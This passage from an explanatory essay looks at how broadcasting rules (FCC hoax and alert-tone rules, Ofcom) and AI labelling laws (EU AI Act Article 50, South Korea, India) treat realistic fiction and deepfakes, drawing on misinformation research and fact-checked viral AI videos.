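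The idea that people accept a claim before rejecting it doesn't fully explain the deepfake results either, since participants had only one claim to reject and plenty of time to do it. Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning leaves a gap in the account of what happened. Participants who ruled out the politician had nobody else to blame for driving the car away. People dislike an unfinished account and may complete it with information they know to be bad. An earlier experiment by Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) supports this in part. Adding a plausible alternative to a specific warning further reduced the influence of withdrawn information but did not eliminate it.

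A label on a drama rarely supplies such an alternative. A viewer of the Corvane film who reads "This is fiction" doesn't learn how vaccine approval works, so the character's explanation remains the only one she has.

### Trivia, short clips and ordinary fiction

One objection is that people care very little about most of what these experiments tested. Somebody who gives a wrong answer about a capital city loses nothing by it, and a psychologist who plants several errors in a short story misleads readers more than most novelists do. Someone who cared about vaccines might question the Corvane film much more closely. The deepfake experiments have a similar weakness. Participants knew only what the researchers gave them about Carter, whereas voters usually know something about a real politician and can look up the rest.

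People are also generally better at keeping fiction apart from fact than laboratory experiments with stories suggest. *Memory of Fictional Information* treats this as a fundamental human capacity and notes that children begin to play pretend at about twelve months.

Not all the material was trivial, however. In earlier work that Appel and Richter describe, Gerrig and Prentice used a story in which characters discussed whether mental illness is contagious and whether brushing teeth does any good. After reading the false versions, people took longer to judge whether such statements were true. The delay is evidence that the story interfered with their judgments, but not that anyone stopped brushing their teeth. Green and Brock used published stories without planted errors, so the objection about trivial material hardly applies to their work. The effects they found were modest, though, and they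 measured opinions only by questionnaire.

It isn't clear that fiction is an especially strong source of error. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* gives reasons on both sides. Absorbed readers may not check a story's claims against what they know, but they may also be too busy following the plot to remember a fact that has little to do with it. By that reasoning, a remark about regulators that matters to the Corvane plot would be more likely to mislead than one that a character makes in passing.

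Laboratory studies may also understate the problem. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds, while real labels are easier to miss. A television serial can repeat a point for months, and its audience may be far more absorbed than students reading for course credit. The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from soap operas made in Africa, Asia and Latin America to teach people about subjects such as literacy and HIV. Appel and Richter cite research that suggests these have large and lasting effects. Audiences were not assigned at random, so other causes may have contributed, and a series designed to persuade is an unusual kind of fiction. But people don't seem to need to believe that the characters exist to learn from these programmes.

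Later corrections have worked better than advance warnings. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, a 2025 study with 443 participants, deepfakes created false memories of political scandals and in some cases cut intended votes by up to 20%, though they were not consistently more effective than plain text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change after the researchers had explained what was false. *Debriefing works* also reports that invented news stories were successfully retracted after an experiment. Broadcasters, unlike researchers, can't make sure their audience stays for the explanation. But a debriefing can identify which claims were false, and a general fiction label cannot. The makers of the Corvane film could end it with a statement that regulators do examine trial data, which viewers would not learn from the "This is fiction" label.

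## What have broadcasting rules required of realistic fiction?

Broadcasting rules deal with the danger that people will mistake fiction for news or a real emergency. Regulators have mostly left alone the background beliefs that a drama can spread. In the United States, the regulator first took an interest the morning after "The War of the Worlds", when Frank McNinch, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), telegraphed CBS for the script and a recording. In a press release that Kahn reprints in *Documents of American Broadcasting*, McNinch called any broadcast that caused such panic "to say the least, regrettable".

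McNinch could do little more, because the FCC had no legal power to censor programmes. A fellow commissioner, T. A. M. Craven, warned that the public did not want a "spineless" radio. A week later McNinch met the heads of the three national networks to talk informally about the words "flash" and "bulletin". They agreed that dramas should use them "with great discretion", and never where they might cause general alarm. According to Broadcast Law Blog, apologies and a promise from CBS ended the inquiry, and Congress passed no law.

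The agreement did not cover notices telling listeners that a program was fiction. It might have helped listeners who knew a play was on but mistook its bulletins for real interruptions. People who tuned in late would still have had to wait up to forty minutes to hear that it was a play.

On 30 October 1974, a station in Providence, Rhode Island, broadcast its own version of "War of the Worlds", and listeners complained. Kahn reports that the FCC sanctioned the station for not having made "sufficiently explicit announcements at the proper times". That left other stations to guess how explicit their announcements had to be and how often to make them.

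### Known falsity, catastrophe and harm

Around 1990 several radio stations invented emergencies. One reported that hostage-takers had seized the station, another that a volcano had erupted nearby. On KROQ in Pasadena, California, a presenter broadcast a friend's fake confession to a murder, and the police spent heavily on investigating it. The FCC could either revoke a station's licence, which was drastic, or send a letter of admonition. It admonished KROQ in *Inquiry into Broadcast of Hoax Murder Confession over Station KROQ-FM, Pasadena California* (1991). *Amendment of Part 73 Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1992) added a rule that allowed fines, which at the time could reach $25,000 for each violation.

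The rule is still in force, and its current text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Broadcast hoaxes* (2024). A station breaks the rule if it broadcasts information about a crime or a catastrophe that it knows is false, can foresee that the broadcast will cause substantial public harm, and directly causes such harm.

The requirement that a station know the information is false protects newsrooms that make honest mistakes, but it does not protect drama, because anyone who broadcasts a play knows that the story is invented. A station is also responsible for its employees, so it cannot defend itself by saying that a presenter acted alone.

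The FCC's rule covers only hoaxes about crimes or catastrophes, which excludes most of the famous ones. A crime is anything that the criminal law punishes, and a catastrophe is a disaster, or an imminent one, involving a violent or sudden event that affects the public. The rule can therefore apply to a hoax about a failing dam, but not to one about a spaghetti harvest or a forgotten film director. When the FCC proposed the rule in *Amendment of Part 73 of the Commission's Rules Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1991), it gave the example of an April Fools' report that a local football star was moving to another team. The commission did not want to punish such a report, even if it upset fans.

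Harm is foreseeable if the station could expect it "with a significant degree of certainty". Stations may presume that the public will behave rationally, and they are less likely to break the rule if a story is hard to believe. The 1991 draft would also have let stations cite the date as a reason they could not foresee harm, if they broadcast on April Fools' Day or Halloween. But in the final order, the FCC refused to treat harm from a very realistic hoax as unforeseeable merely because it aired on April Fools' Day.

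The harm must also be real and begin at once. It must damage property or public health or safety, or draw police and other emergency services away from their duties. A few questions to the police would probably not be enough. The rule therefore depends on the effects of a broadcast and hardly at all on what the audience believes. The woman in Skåne who thought everybody was going to die stayed at home, so her fear would probably not have counted as harm. A reckless station can also escape the rule because its listeners happened to be sceptical. The FCC raised this objection to its own proposal in 1991 but kept the requirement.

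### The footnote about disclaimers

The FCC presumes that a programme poses no foreseeable harm if the station airs a disclaimer that "clearly characterizes the program as a fiction" and presents it in a way that is reasonable under the circumstances. Footnote 26 of the 1992 order gives examples of reasonable presentation but sets no fixed minimum. A station could broadcast the disclaimer at the start and end of the programme, with "no more than 15 minutes" between disclaimers. The footnote adds that most fiction needs no disclaimer, because nobody could reasonably take it for a report of a crime or catastrophe.

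The condition about clarity would exclude several notices that broadcasters have used. RTBF's "This is perhaps not a fiction" would fail, and the *Megalodon* notice about "dramatized" events probably would too. An origin label such as "AI generated" would presumably also fail.

CBS's 1938 broadcast would have met only part of the footnote's standard. It had notices at the beginning and the end, but the gap between the first and second notices was far too long. An FCC consumer leaflet, in a copy from 2004, describes the Welles broadcast and says, too broadly, that "this type of broadcast is against the law". A station could air the same play today with a clear notice every 15 minutes and benefit from the presumption. Even without notices, the station would break the hoax rule only if the play did foreseeable and substantial damage.

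### What a notice every fifteen minutes achieves

Suppose the makers of the dam bulletin extend it to an hour or more and start a ten-second caption every fifteen minutes. A viewer who tunes in late then waits at most fifteen minutes for a caption. If people are equally likely to switch on at any moment, the average wait is about seven and a half minutes.

This is a large improvement on 1938. Clifford Sickles's family in Illinois, who switched off about halfway through the play, would have heard a notice fifteen minutes in if they were already listening. But seven and a half minutes is enough time to ring a relative, who may then ring somebody else, and neither of those two people might ever see the caption.

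Excerpts are much less likely to include the caption. A 60-second excerpt contains at least part of it if the excerpt starts less than 60 seconds before the caption appears or during the ten seconds it is on screen. That is 70 of 900 possible starting seconds, or 7.8%. The excerpt contains the whole caption only if it starts in the 50 seconds before the caption appears, which is 50 of 900, or 5.6%. The table shows the results for other lengths, calculated in the same way.

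| Length of excerpt | Contains some of the caption | Contains all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 60 seconds | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| 5 minutes | 34% | 32% |

These figures are based on excerpts cut at random, but people share the moment when the water arrives. A maker who wanted the label to stay with the excerpt could put the caption over that moment, though somebody who wanted to deceive people would cut around the caption.

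To get a complete 10-second caption into every 60-second excerpt, the makers would have to show one every 50 seconds, so it would be on screen for a fifth of the programme. They might as well keep it on screen throughout, since a permanent caption appears in every excerpt unless somebody crops or covers it. The hoaxes that led to the 1992 rule were all on radio, which has no real equivalent because an announcer can't talk through an entire play.

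### Free speech

CBS, NBC, National Public Radio, the National Association of Broadcasters and the law firm Haley, Bader & Potts opposed the hoax rule. They argued that harmful hoaxes were rare and that stations already had good reasons to avoid them, such as lawsuits, criminal penalties and the loss of their audience's trust. They also feared that vague terms such as "public harm" would make broadcasters drop legitimate programmes. CBS, NBC and National Public Radio asked the FCC to exempt dramatisations.

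The FCC refused a general exemption and offered the presumption about disclaimers instead. It said the government had a compelling interest in keeping the police and emergency services free for real emergencies, and that a rule with so many conditions was the least restrictive way to protect that interest. It also cited a California case in which a radio contest sent listeners racing to find a presenter, and one of them caused a fatal accident. The court held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, did not prevent the station from being held liable.

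That case is a weak precedent for fiction because the station had urged its listeners to hurry, as the FCC acknowledges in a footnote, whereas a play about a burst dam contains no request for listeners to act. The broadcasters' worry about vagueness also had some merit, since the FCC declined to define "substantial" and left it to the facts of each case. For drama, though, the footnote removes much of the uncertainty, because a producer can follow it without predicting how the audience will react.

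In March 2020 the campaign group Free Press asked the FCC to apply the rule to stations that had aired President Trump's statements about COVID-19, and to recommend that broadcasters disclose when such information was false or scientifically suspect. The FCC refused eleven days later in *Free Press Emergency Petition for Inquiry Into Broadcast of False Information* (2020). The commission wrote that it had applied the rule "narrowly", and that stations covering a president's remarks in a fast-moving crisis were not knowingly broadcasting falsehoods. It also wrote that recommending disclaimers would be "government coercion by another name".

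This is in slight tension with the 1992 order, in which the FCC encouraged disclaimers by rewarding them. But a producer knows that a play is invented, while a newsroom in March 2020 could not know which medical claims would turn out to be wrong. According to the letter, the rule also does not extend to individuals or cable news networks. It would therefore not have covered the mermaid and megalodon films, which aired on cable channels, even if they had caused public harm.

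In March 2026 FCC chairman Brendan Carr used the word "hoax" much more loosely than the hoax rule does, warning stations "running hoaxes and news distortions" that they could lose their licences, as Bloomberg Government reports in *FCC's Carr Threatens Broadcast Licenses Over News Coverage* (2026). He was objecting to news coverage, not drama. *Response to Brendan Carr 3.26* (2026) points out that the hoax rule is much narrower than the FCC's separate policy against distorting the news. Under the rule's wording, a slanted report is not a hoax unless the station knows it is false and it does immediate damage.

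### Sounds that fiction may not use

Before the 1992 rule existed, the FCC did fine one station for a hoax of the period. The St. Louis rock station KSHE had to pay $25,000 under an older law against false distress signals. On 29 January 1991, two weeks into the Gulf War, its presenter John Ulett announced on air that the United States was under nuclear attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Radio* (1991) column reports that listeners could hear a background tone like the one that accompanied official emergency messages. The station said its managers had known nothing about the hoax and suspended Ulett for a week.

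A separate FCC rule now restricts use of the sounds of the Emergency Alert System, which warns the public of tornadoes and other dangers. It bans the system's codes and attention signal "or a recording or simulation thereof" (Nyman and Cohen, 2017, *FCC Enforcement Monitor*), except in real emergencies, authorised tests and certain public service announcements. A drama may not use the tones even with a disclaimer.

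The FCC has enforced its rule against misusing emergency alert tones on programmes that nobody could mistake for news. It proposed a fine of $272,000 over an April 2018 episode of the CBS sitcom *Young Sheldon*. The producers had altered the tone, but the FCC found that it "still audibly resembled" the real one, according to In Compliance's *More Fines for Misuse of Emergency Alert System Tones*. The Nevada Broadcasters Association's *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2024) describes a December 2024 settlement covering three programmes, including another *Young Sheldon* episode shown in May 2023. CBS's owner, Paramount, agreed to pay $244,952, as Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2025) reports. The rule also applies to factual programmes. American Public Media Group paid $86,400 over a BBC history programme about a tornado, according to Radio Online's *APMG to Pay $86K Over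 Unauthorized EAS Tone Broadcasts*.

These penalties make more sense given that the tones can trigger broadcast equipment as well as mislead a sitcom's viewers. Stations monitor one another, and their equipment can pass an alert on automatically, whether or not a caption labels the program as fiction. In 2014 the radio host Bobby Bones played a recording of an old test on a show that more than 70 stations carried. Some of them retransmitted the signal, and false alerts spread across several states. The FCC settled the case for $1 million.

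The FCC's other concern is that false alerts make real ones seem less urgent. A reserved sound can identify a real warning only as long as fiction doesn't use it. The networks had applied similar reasoning to the words "flash" and "bulletin" in 1938, and VRT applied it to its journalists when it kept them out of the Belgian hoax. A reserved sound would have helped viewers in Milwaukee in 1984, who had to tell genuine tornado bulletins from a film about a nuclear bomb. However, a broadcast without an alert tone isn't necessarily fiction, since most real news has no alert tone either.

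### Ofcom and the misled audience

Rule 2.10 of the Broadcasting Code set by Ofcom, the British regulator, requires broadcasters to present simulated news in dramas, documentaries and other programmes so that there is "no reasonable possibility of the audience being misled" into taking it for actual news (Ofcom, *Section two*, 2021, updated February 2024). The rule does not mention disclaimers. It applies to any subject, and a broadcaster can break it even if no one is harmed.

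The makers of the dam bulletin would therefore get different advice in the United States and Britain. An American lawyer could tell them to put a clear notice at the start, at the end and every fifteen minutes in between. The FCC's presumption would then favour them even if a familiar newsreader read the bulletin and thousands of viewers believed it. In Britain, the same notices might not be enough if that newsreader read it, though a sketch in a comedy show might need no notice at all.

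Ofcom's test is closer to what matters, but harder to apply before a broadcast. "No reasonable possibility" cannot mean that nobody is fooled, because one person like the woman who believed in *The Archers* would then be enough to keep any drama off the air. Regulators must judge how many mistaken viewers are too many, and they seldom have a survey to help them. Belgium's regulator faced a similar question when it applied RTBF's internal rule that confusion must be reasonably prevented.

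Rule 2.10 covers only simulated news, so it might not apply to another programme like *Ghostwatch*, which imitated a live investigation. The Broadcasting Standards Council found that *Ghostwatch* had not given viewers sufficient hints that it was fiction. Other rules in the same section could apply to such a programme. Portrayals of factual matters must not materially mislead, and broadcasters must make clear when a demonstration of the paranormal is for entertainment.

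Britain is now extending rules of this kind to streaming. According to CMS's *Media Act 2024*, a new code will apply to on-demand services with more than 500,000 average monthly users in the UK, probably including Netflix and Disney+. Ofcom's draft, published in May 2026, closely follows the Broadcasting Code, and the final version is due to take effect a year after it is published. Osborne Clarke's *UK Media Act* notes that account pages on video-sharing platforms are exempt. The British code would therefore not cover someone who posted the dam bulletin on their own page, and neither would the American hoax rule, which binds only broadcasting stations.

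## What do AI labelling rules require of realistic fiction?

Neither Ofcom's planned streaming code nor the American hoax rule would cover someone who posted the dam bulletin on their own page. If they had made it with AI, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act might. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires deep fakes to carry a label disclosing their artificial origin. It treats fiction differently mainly by allowing openly fictional works to carry a less intrusive label.

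### The Act, the guidelines and the code

Only the Act is binding. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets Article 50, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June, is voluntary. Signing it gives organisations a recognised way to show that they comply, though not conclusive proof, and those that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

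By 18 November, 219 organisations had signed the part of the code on visible labels, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Lufthansa, Bulgari, many advertising agencies and a few news sites, but not RTBF. Broadcasters that haven't signed must still obey the Act. The maximum fine for a company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower).

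Article 50 sets separate duties for providers and deployers. Providers, the companies that offer generative AI systems, must ensure that software can detect marks in the output. Deployers, the people and organisations that use such a system professionally, must tell the audience about a deep fake in a way that needs no special tool. A production company therefore can't rely on an invisible watermark from its video generator's provider. A channel that merely transmits the finished programme is not a deployer, and the Commission can only encourage it to leave the label on.

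### Four criteria for a deep fake

The guidelines divide the Act's definition of a deep fake into four criteria. An AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video is a deep fake only if it meets all four.

1. It closely resembles its subject, though it need not be identical.
2. The subject exists. The Commission also counts anything that plausibly could exist or could have existed.
3. The subject is a person, object, place, entity or event. ("Entity" here means an animal or some other living thing.)
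4. The content would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

Most realistic fiction meets the second criterion. The valley in the dam bulletin, for example, is invented but could easily exist. A court might still read "existing" more literally, because the Act's definition does not include the Commission's wider meaning.

Under the fourth criterion, content can mislead people about either its authenticity (where it came from, for example whether a real person spoke the words) or its truthfulness (whether its facts are correct). A deep fake can therefore contain accurate news. The European Commission gives the example of a newspaper podcast that discusses news events in cloned versions of its regular presenters' voices.

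Whether a video counts as a deep fake also depends on context. A film with real actors in front of a generated prairie is not a deep fake, because audiences don't expect film scenery to be authentic. A film with fully generated actors is likely to be one. A dam bulletin with human actors and a generated flood falls between these examples, but it would probably count as a deep fake because the flood is the event being reported and not just scenery.

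The maker's intentions are irrelevant. Makers must consider everyone likely to watch, including children and people who know little about AI, and it may be enough that the content would mislead those groups. The FCC, by contrast, lets stations presume that the public will behave rationally.

### The ordinary label

Deployers must label a deep fake clearly, at the latest when a person is first exposed to it. The Commission applies this to each viewer separately, so someone who joins late is first exposed when they tune in. A label at the beginning is not enough if the deployer can foresee that some people will miss it, so CBS's 1938 broadcast of *The War of the Worlds* would have failed this test. In such cases, the deployer should add later labels where possible.

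The code is more specific, requiring signatories to show the label at the start of a video, again after interruptions such as advertisements and, where possible, at regular intervals. The European Commission also encourages them to keep it on screen throughout. The code's reasons for repeating the label are that viewers may join late or see only a screenshot or clip, but it sets no maximum gap comparable to the FCC's fifteen minutes. For audio-only content, the label is a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning, with reminders where appropriate.

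The main element of a visible label must be the capital letters "AI". The Commission offers three free icons, which read "AI GENERATED", "AI MODIFIED" and "AI". In user tests in several EU countries, designs that included a word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and more noticeable.

### "Evidently" fictional

Article 50 sets a lighter disclosure duty for deep fakes in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work or programme". The maker must still disclose that the work contains them, but may do so in a way that suits the work and doesn't spoil it for the audience.

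Realistic fiction easily qualifies as fiction, because the European Commission's guidelines define fictional works as cultural works that involve people or events in an imaginary but lifelike setting. The requirement that a work be "evidently" fictional is harder to meet. The Commission interprets it strictly and excludes any work whose nature might be unclear to its audience. Makers should consider whether the style is typical of fiction, whether people associate the channel or venue with fiction, and what the audience expects. If a deep fake is both informative and fictional, its informative character "should always prevail", and the ordinary duty applies.

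Much the same signs have failed to alert audiences before. *Forgotten Silver* was shown in a drama slot and *Amnèsia* in a fiction slot, yet many people believed them. A producer who relies on the schedule to make a programme evidently fictional is therefore taking a risk.

Under the lighter duty, signatories of the code use the same kind of icon but have more choice about where to put it. Online, it may appear beside the video instead of inside the picture. In a cinema, it may be on the ticket or in a leaflet. People must be able to notice it without taking any extra step, and they must still receive it by the time they are first exposed to the work.

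That last condition rules out relying on end credits alone. The European Commission's *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (2026), from May, stated that disclosure in end credits does not comply with Article 50. The final guidelines lack that sentence, and the code lists "beginning/ end credits" among its examples of places for a label on fiction. But the same item in the code, like the Act, requires disclosure by first exposure, which happens before the closing credits. The law firm Orrick reaches the same conclusion in its *EU AI Act* (2026), although some of its paragraph references are to the draft. A maker can put a second label in the credits, but a notice only at the end, as in the mermaid films, would not be enough.

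### The end of Belgium, with generated presenters

Suppose RTBF remade "Bye Bye Belgium", its 2006 hoax about the secession of Flanders, with an AI copy of a familiar newsreader, invented reporters and AI-generated crowds outside the royal palace. Suppose too that it made the programme in-house and again interrupted an evening of current affairs to show it.

The programme meets all four criteria for a deep fake. The newsreader and the palace closely resemble the real ones. The reporters are invented, but such people could exist, and a secession could plausibly happen. The report is not authentic because the real newsreader never spoke the words, and it is not truthful because Belgium has not split. Viewers who had been watching current affairs would have good reason to think it was both. RTBF is the deployer because it decided how to use the AI.

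RTBF's programme is fictional, but not evidently so, because it is styled as news and shown on a channel that carries real news, to an audience that expects news. The authorities could also treat it as partly informative because, like the original, it is meant to start a serious debate about the country's future. Either reason would be enough to require the ordinary label, even if RTBF argued for the lighter duty because the programme is satirical and fictional.

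RTBF should therefore put "AI GENERATED" in the picture from the first frame, perhaps in the top right corner, where the code suggests an icon might go. The label needs repeating because many viewers join late. In 2006, at least 47% of the peak audience had tuned in after the report began. Showing the icon at regular intervals would satisfy the code, but a permanent one would be safer because no viewer would have to wait for it. A spoken notice would help people listening from another room, but under the code it cannot replace the visible one.

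The same programme could qualify for the lighter duty if a cinema showed it in a season of political dramas, with a poster that called it fiction, because the audience would know what it was watching. RTBF could then put the AI label on the ticket or in the programme notes.

It is less clear whether a permanent "This is a fiction" caption would have the same effect on television. The caption would make it much more evident that the programme is fiction, and the factors in the guidelines leave room for that argument. If authorities accepted it, broadcasters would have a reason to add fiction labels voluntarily, because they could then use a less obtrusive AI label. But the rule about informative content might still prevent RTBF from using the less obtrusive label on a programme it intended as a contribution to public debate.

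### The same icon on true and false news

Viewers cannot tell from an "AI GENERATED" icon whether the reported end of Belgium is real. They might conclude that the whole report is invented, or that RTBF has begun using a generated newsreader to read real news. The table compares four versions of the bulletin.

| Version | Has Belgium split? | Label under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated presenter, shown as a news flash | No | Ordinary AI label |
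| Generated presenter, shown in a cinema as a drama | No | Lighter AI label |
| Human presenter and no AI, shown as a news flash | No | None |
| Generated presenter reads a report of a real secession | Yes | Ordinary AI label |

The first and last versions would carry the same icon, although one is a hoax and the other is real news of national importance. The third version, the one RTBF broadcast, would carry no AI label.

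This is deliberate. A recital in the code explains that the label is meant to inform people about artificial origin, not about "the trustworthiness of the content". But the definition of a deep fake depends partly on whether content falsely appears truthful, so the maker has to consider whether the audience will be misled about the facts, even though the label has to disclose only that AI was involved.

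RTBF could solve the problem by putting "This is a fiction" next to the icon. Article 50 neither requires nor forbids this. In 2006, RTBF broke a rule that broadcasters must present fiction about real matters as fiction. A rule like that could still require the added words, because the AI Act leaves other media law in place.

Sometimes an origin label does reveal that a work is fiction. If someone remade *Forgotten Silver* with AI, the icon would appear over footage that Colin McKenzie had supposedly shot decades earlier, and a viewer who noticed it would know that he had not. The label would reveal the fiction because the story depends on the footage being a genuine old recording. A label on the newsreader does not make the secession less believable, because that story does not depend on who reads the news.

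Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, separately requires very large online platforms to reduce systemic risks. One way they may do this is to mark generated or manipulated media that falsely appears authentic or truthful. The European Commission points out that this covers content made with any tool, so it might include some hoaxes made without AI. It is doubtful whether a scene that actors simply performed on camera would count as "generated or manipulated".

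### Dragons and mermaids

The Commission excludes some unrealistic subjects from the definition of a deep fake. Its examples include dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying without mechanical aids. These defy the laws of nature or accepted biology and, the Commission says, "have no potential to mislead".

Mermaids fit the first half of that description because biologists don't accept that they exist. But an AI remake of Animal Planet's mermaid film would not fit the second half, because the original persuaded some of its viewers. The film also showed government scientists, and AI-generated scientists could be deep fakes even if the mermaids were not. Similarly, in an AI remake of Welles's Martian broadcast, the reporter, professors and secretary of the interior could be deep fakes even if the Martians were not.

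The exemption, read with its condition, fits the historical record fairly well, but a producer may remember the example of dragons and overlook the condition. Charlie Foley's *Dragons: A Fantasy Made Real* combined dragons with real biology, and a child who missed the title might well have believed parts of it. The makers of a similar film would have to consider such children. They would also be the first to judge whether anyone might be misled, and they would have a commercial reason to decide that nobody would be.

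*Megalodon* is an easier case because the shark once existed, which satisfies the second criterion, and the programme's scientists and victims were the sort of people who might appear in a real documentary.

### Reposts

Deployers need not consider how third parties might spread a deep fake beyond its reasonably foreseeable audience. The European Commission gives the example of a video that a company shows only to subscribers rather than the general public. This limit is reasonable, since otherwise a training film for fifty employees would need a label suitable for anyone online. But someone who posts a video publicly on a site built for sharing has little excuse under this rule.

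The bigger weakness is in where the lighter duty allows the label to go. The 2024 parody of Kamala Harris carried the word "parody" in the text of Christopher Kohls's post, and Elon Musk shared the video without it. Kohls is American, but the guidelines also cover people outside the EU who foresee that an audience there will see their deep fakes, for instance because they post them on the open internet. (His video itself predates August 2026, so nobody has to label it now.)

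If a professional satirist posted a similar video today as evident satire, the AI label could sit beside the frame and disappear in the same way. If the satire were not evident, the label would normally have to be in the picture, where it would survive sharing unless somebody cropped it out. A video that its original audience easily recognises as fiction can therefore carry the kind of label most likely to be lost when the video reaches people who don't recognise it.

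Someone who only shares a video that others made is not a deployer, so Musk would have had no duty under Article 50. The code encourages signatories to work with platforms to keep labels attached, including labels on fiction. The provider's machine-readable marks may also remain in the video, but they help viewers only if a platform checks for them and displays the result.

### Hobbyists and novelists

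Article 50's duty to label deep fakes does not apply to people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, even if they publish the result. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, gives making deep fakes and posting them on social media as an example of personal use. This use becomes professional if the person regularly earns money from it or does it as part of a trade or business.

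A teenager could therefore generate a clip of a burst dam as a joke and post it to ten million people without having to label it under Article 50. Exempting personal use makes sense for families who put a talking reindeer on a Christmas card. But viewers can't tell from a clip whether its maker does this for a living, and the clip is equally misleading either way. A new series like *lonelygirl15* might or might not need a label, depending on when its makers started to profit from it.

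Text falls under a different rule, because a deep fake can only be an image, sound or video. Deployers must label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and they are exempt if a human has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The draft guidelines listed novels and poems "in any genre" as outside this duty, but the final version mentions only "fantasy novels". That leaves some doubt about a realistic novel written as, say, a leaked government report, though it would probably still be exempt because its purpose is not to inform the public.

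There is little reason to think that written fiction is safer than video, since *Ong's Hat*, the Onion article that Fars copied and the short stories in Marsh's experiments all misled readers. Under Article 50, a satirical site could publish an AI-written story about Kim Jong-un without an AI label, but would need one for a lifelike AI-generated video of the same joke. Lawmakers may have judged that people trust video more than text. Exempting novels also avoids labelling works that almost everyone already takes to be invented.

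### Why fiction gets a lighter label

The Commission justifies the lighter duty on the ground that labels could affect freedom of expression and the freedom of the arts. For example, when a feature film uses AI to make a sixty-year-old actor look twenty, the audience already knows that the story is fiction. An icon in the corner for two hours would spoil the picture without correcting any mistake about the plot. Viewers would learn from it that AI had altered the actor's face, but they could learn that just as well from a line of text before the film begins.

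Barata Mir (2025), in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, a paper published by the technology industry group CCIA, argues more generally for a flexible approach to Article 50. The argument is strong for evident fiction, because neither the maker nor the audience loses much when the use of AI is disclosed in a less prominent place.

It is weaker for works that depend on uncertainty, but those are the works that artists may most want to protect. The Onion argued that readers must first take a parody seriously to learn anything from it. Under Article 50, a convincing video satire is more likely to need a label in the picture because its nature is less evident. A satirist could fairly complain that the law favours clumsy imitation. The best answer is that a convincing imitation is also the most likely to fool people who stop watching before the joke becomes clear. The label may also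 harm the satire less than it seems to, because it reveals how the satirist made the joke but doesn't explain the joke itself.

### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI law has been fully in force since 22 January 2026 (Park, 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). It makes AI businesses responsible for labelling, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that they must normally label a video deep fake throughout, but may label an artistic or creative work in a way that does not interfere with people's enjoyment of it. This closely resembles the European rule, but neither summary mentions the European requirement that the work be evidently artistic. A remade Belgian bulletin might therefore qualify for the lighter label more easily in South Korea than in the EU. Games companies have complained that the rules are vague, and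 ZUM News reported that regulators had allowed unobtrusive labels in games without setting concrete standards for them.

India has required platforms to label synthetic audio and video since 20 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). The rules cover material that is indistinguishable from reality, but not pure text. Clear parodies may fall outside them, but Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* describes satire, adaptations and re-enactments as a grey area, because people differ over what they can distinguish from reality. A platform would have to judge whether a fictional news bulletin is distinguishable from reality, possibly without knowing where it came from. California tried to require a parody notice, which would at least have told viewers that somebody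 had altered the video as a joke, but a court blocked it.

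## Do viewers see and understand labels on AI-generated fiction?

A legal duty to label AI video helps viewers only if the label appears when they watch and they understand what it means. In 2026 fact-checkers documented several invented scenes that people shared as real, even though the maker or the platform had disclosed something about them.

### A balcony in Italy, then in Mexico

On 28 January 2026, Volkan Evcil, a creator from Turkey, posted an AI-generated video on Instagram in which a wedding party dances on a balcony until it collapses. He added Instagram's AI label, but wrote in the caption that a balcony had collapsed at a wedding in Italy. On 23 July, an X account reposted the video with an Arabic caption that placed the accident in Mexico. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, traced the video to Evcil through his watermark, which is written both forwards and backwards so that it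 stays legible in mirrored copies.

The watermark was still on the video six months later, after a change of platform. But it contained only a copyright notice with Evcil's name, and nothing in it indicated that the wedding was fictional. The word "fiction" in the same place would presumably have survived too.

Even before the repost, Instagram's label did little to show that the video was fiction. Anyone who tapped it learned only that AI might have been used for anything "from photo retouching to generating entirely new content". A careful reader could still conclude that a real balcony had fallen in Italy and that Evcil had used AI to sharpen the footage.

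On 5 December an X user posted a video of a woman freeing a doe trapped behind a crash barrier and captioned it as a real rescue. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found X's "Made with AI" label on the same post. Viewers would see that the label contradicted the caption only if they took "Made with AI" to mean that the rescue never happened. Neither fact-check reports how many people believed the scenes.

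### "Fiction" in the small print

Some makers put a fiction label somewhere other than on the video. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, a clip of a small boy crying "Daddy" beside a flag-draped coffin got 1.1 million views on Facebook within about a day. PolitiFact's *Video of toddler crying over US service member killed in Iran* reports that one of the pages that posted it, Critter PD, had a line in its bio about posting "fictional content for a real cause". People who saw the clip in their feeds had no reason to open the bio unless they already had doubts.

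In the autumn of 2025, AI-generated videos showed elderly residents of the "Basin Creek retirement village" in Halloween costumes. The videos' makers called the village a "fictional world" in their TikTok description, but they had removed the watermark of Sora, the OpenAI video generator they used. An Instagram video of the residents had 1.9 million likes by 30 October, and many commenters praised the people in it. The TikTok account linked to a gift shop that sold shirts for $29.99, with a pop-up that read that purchases would "help keep Basin Creek running". PolitiFact found no disclaimer in the shop, where viewers who thought the village was real could lose money.

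### Murders without a notice

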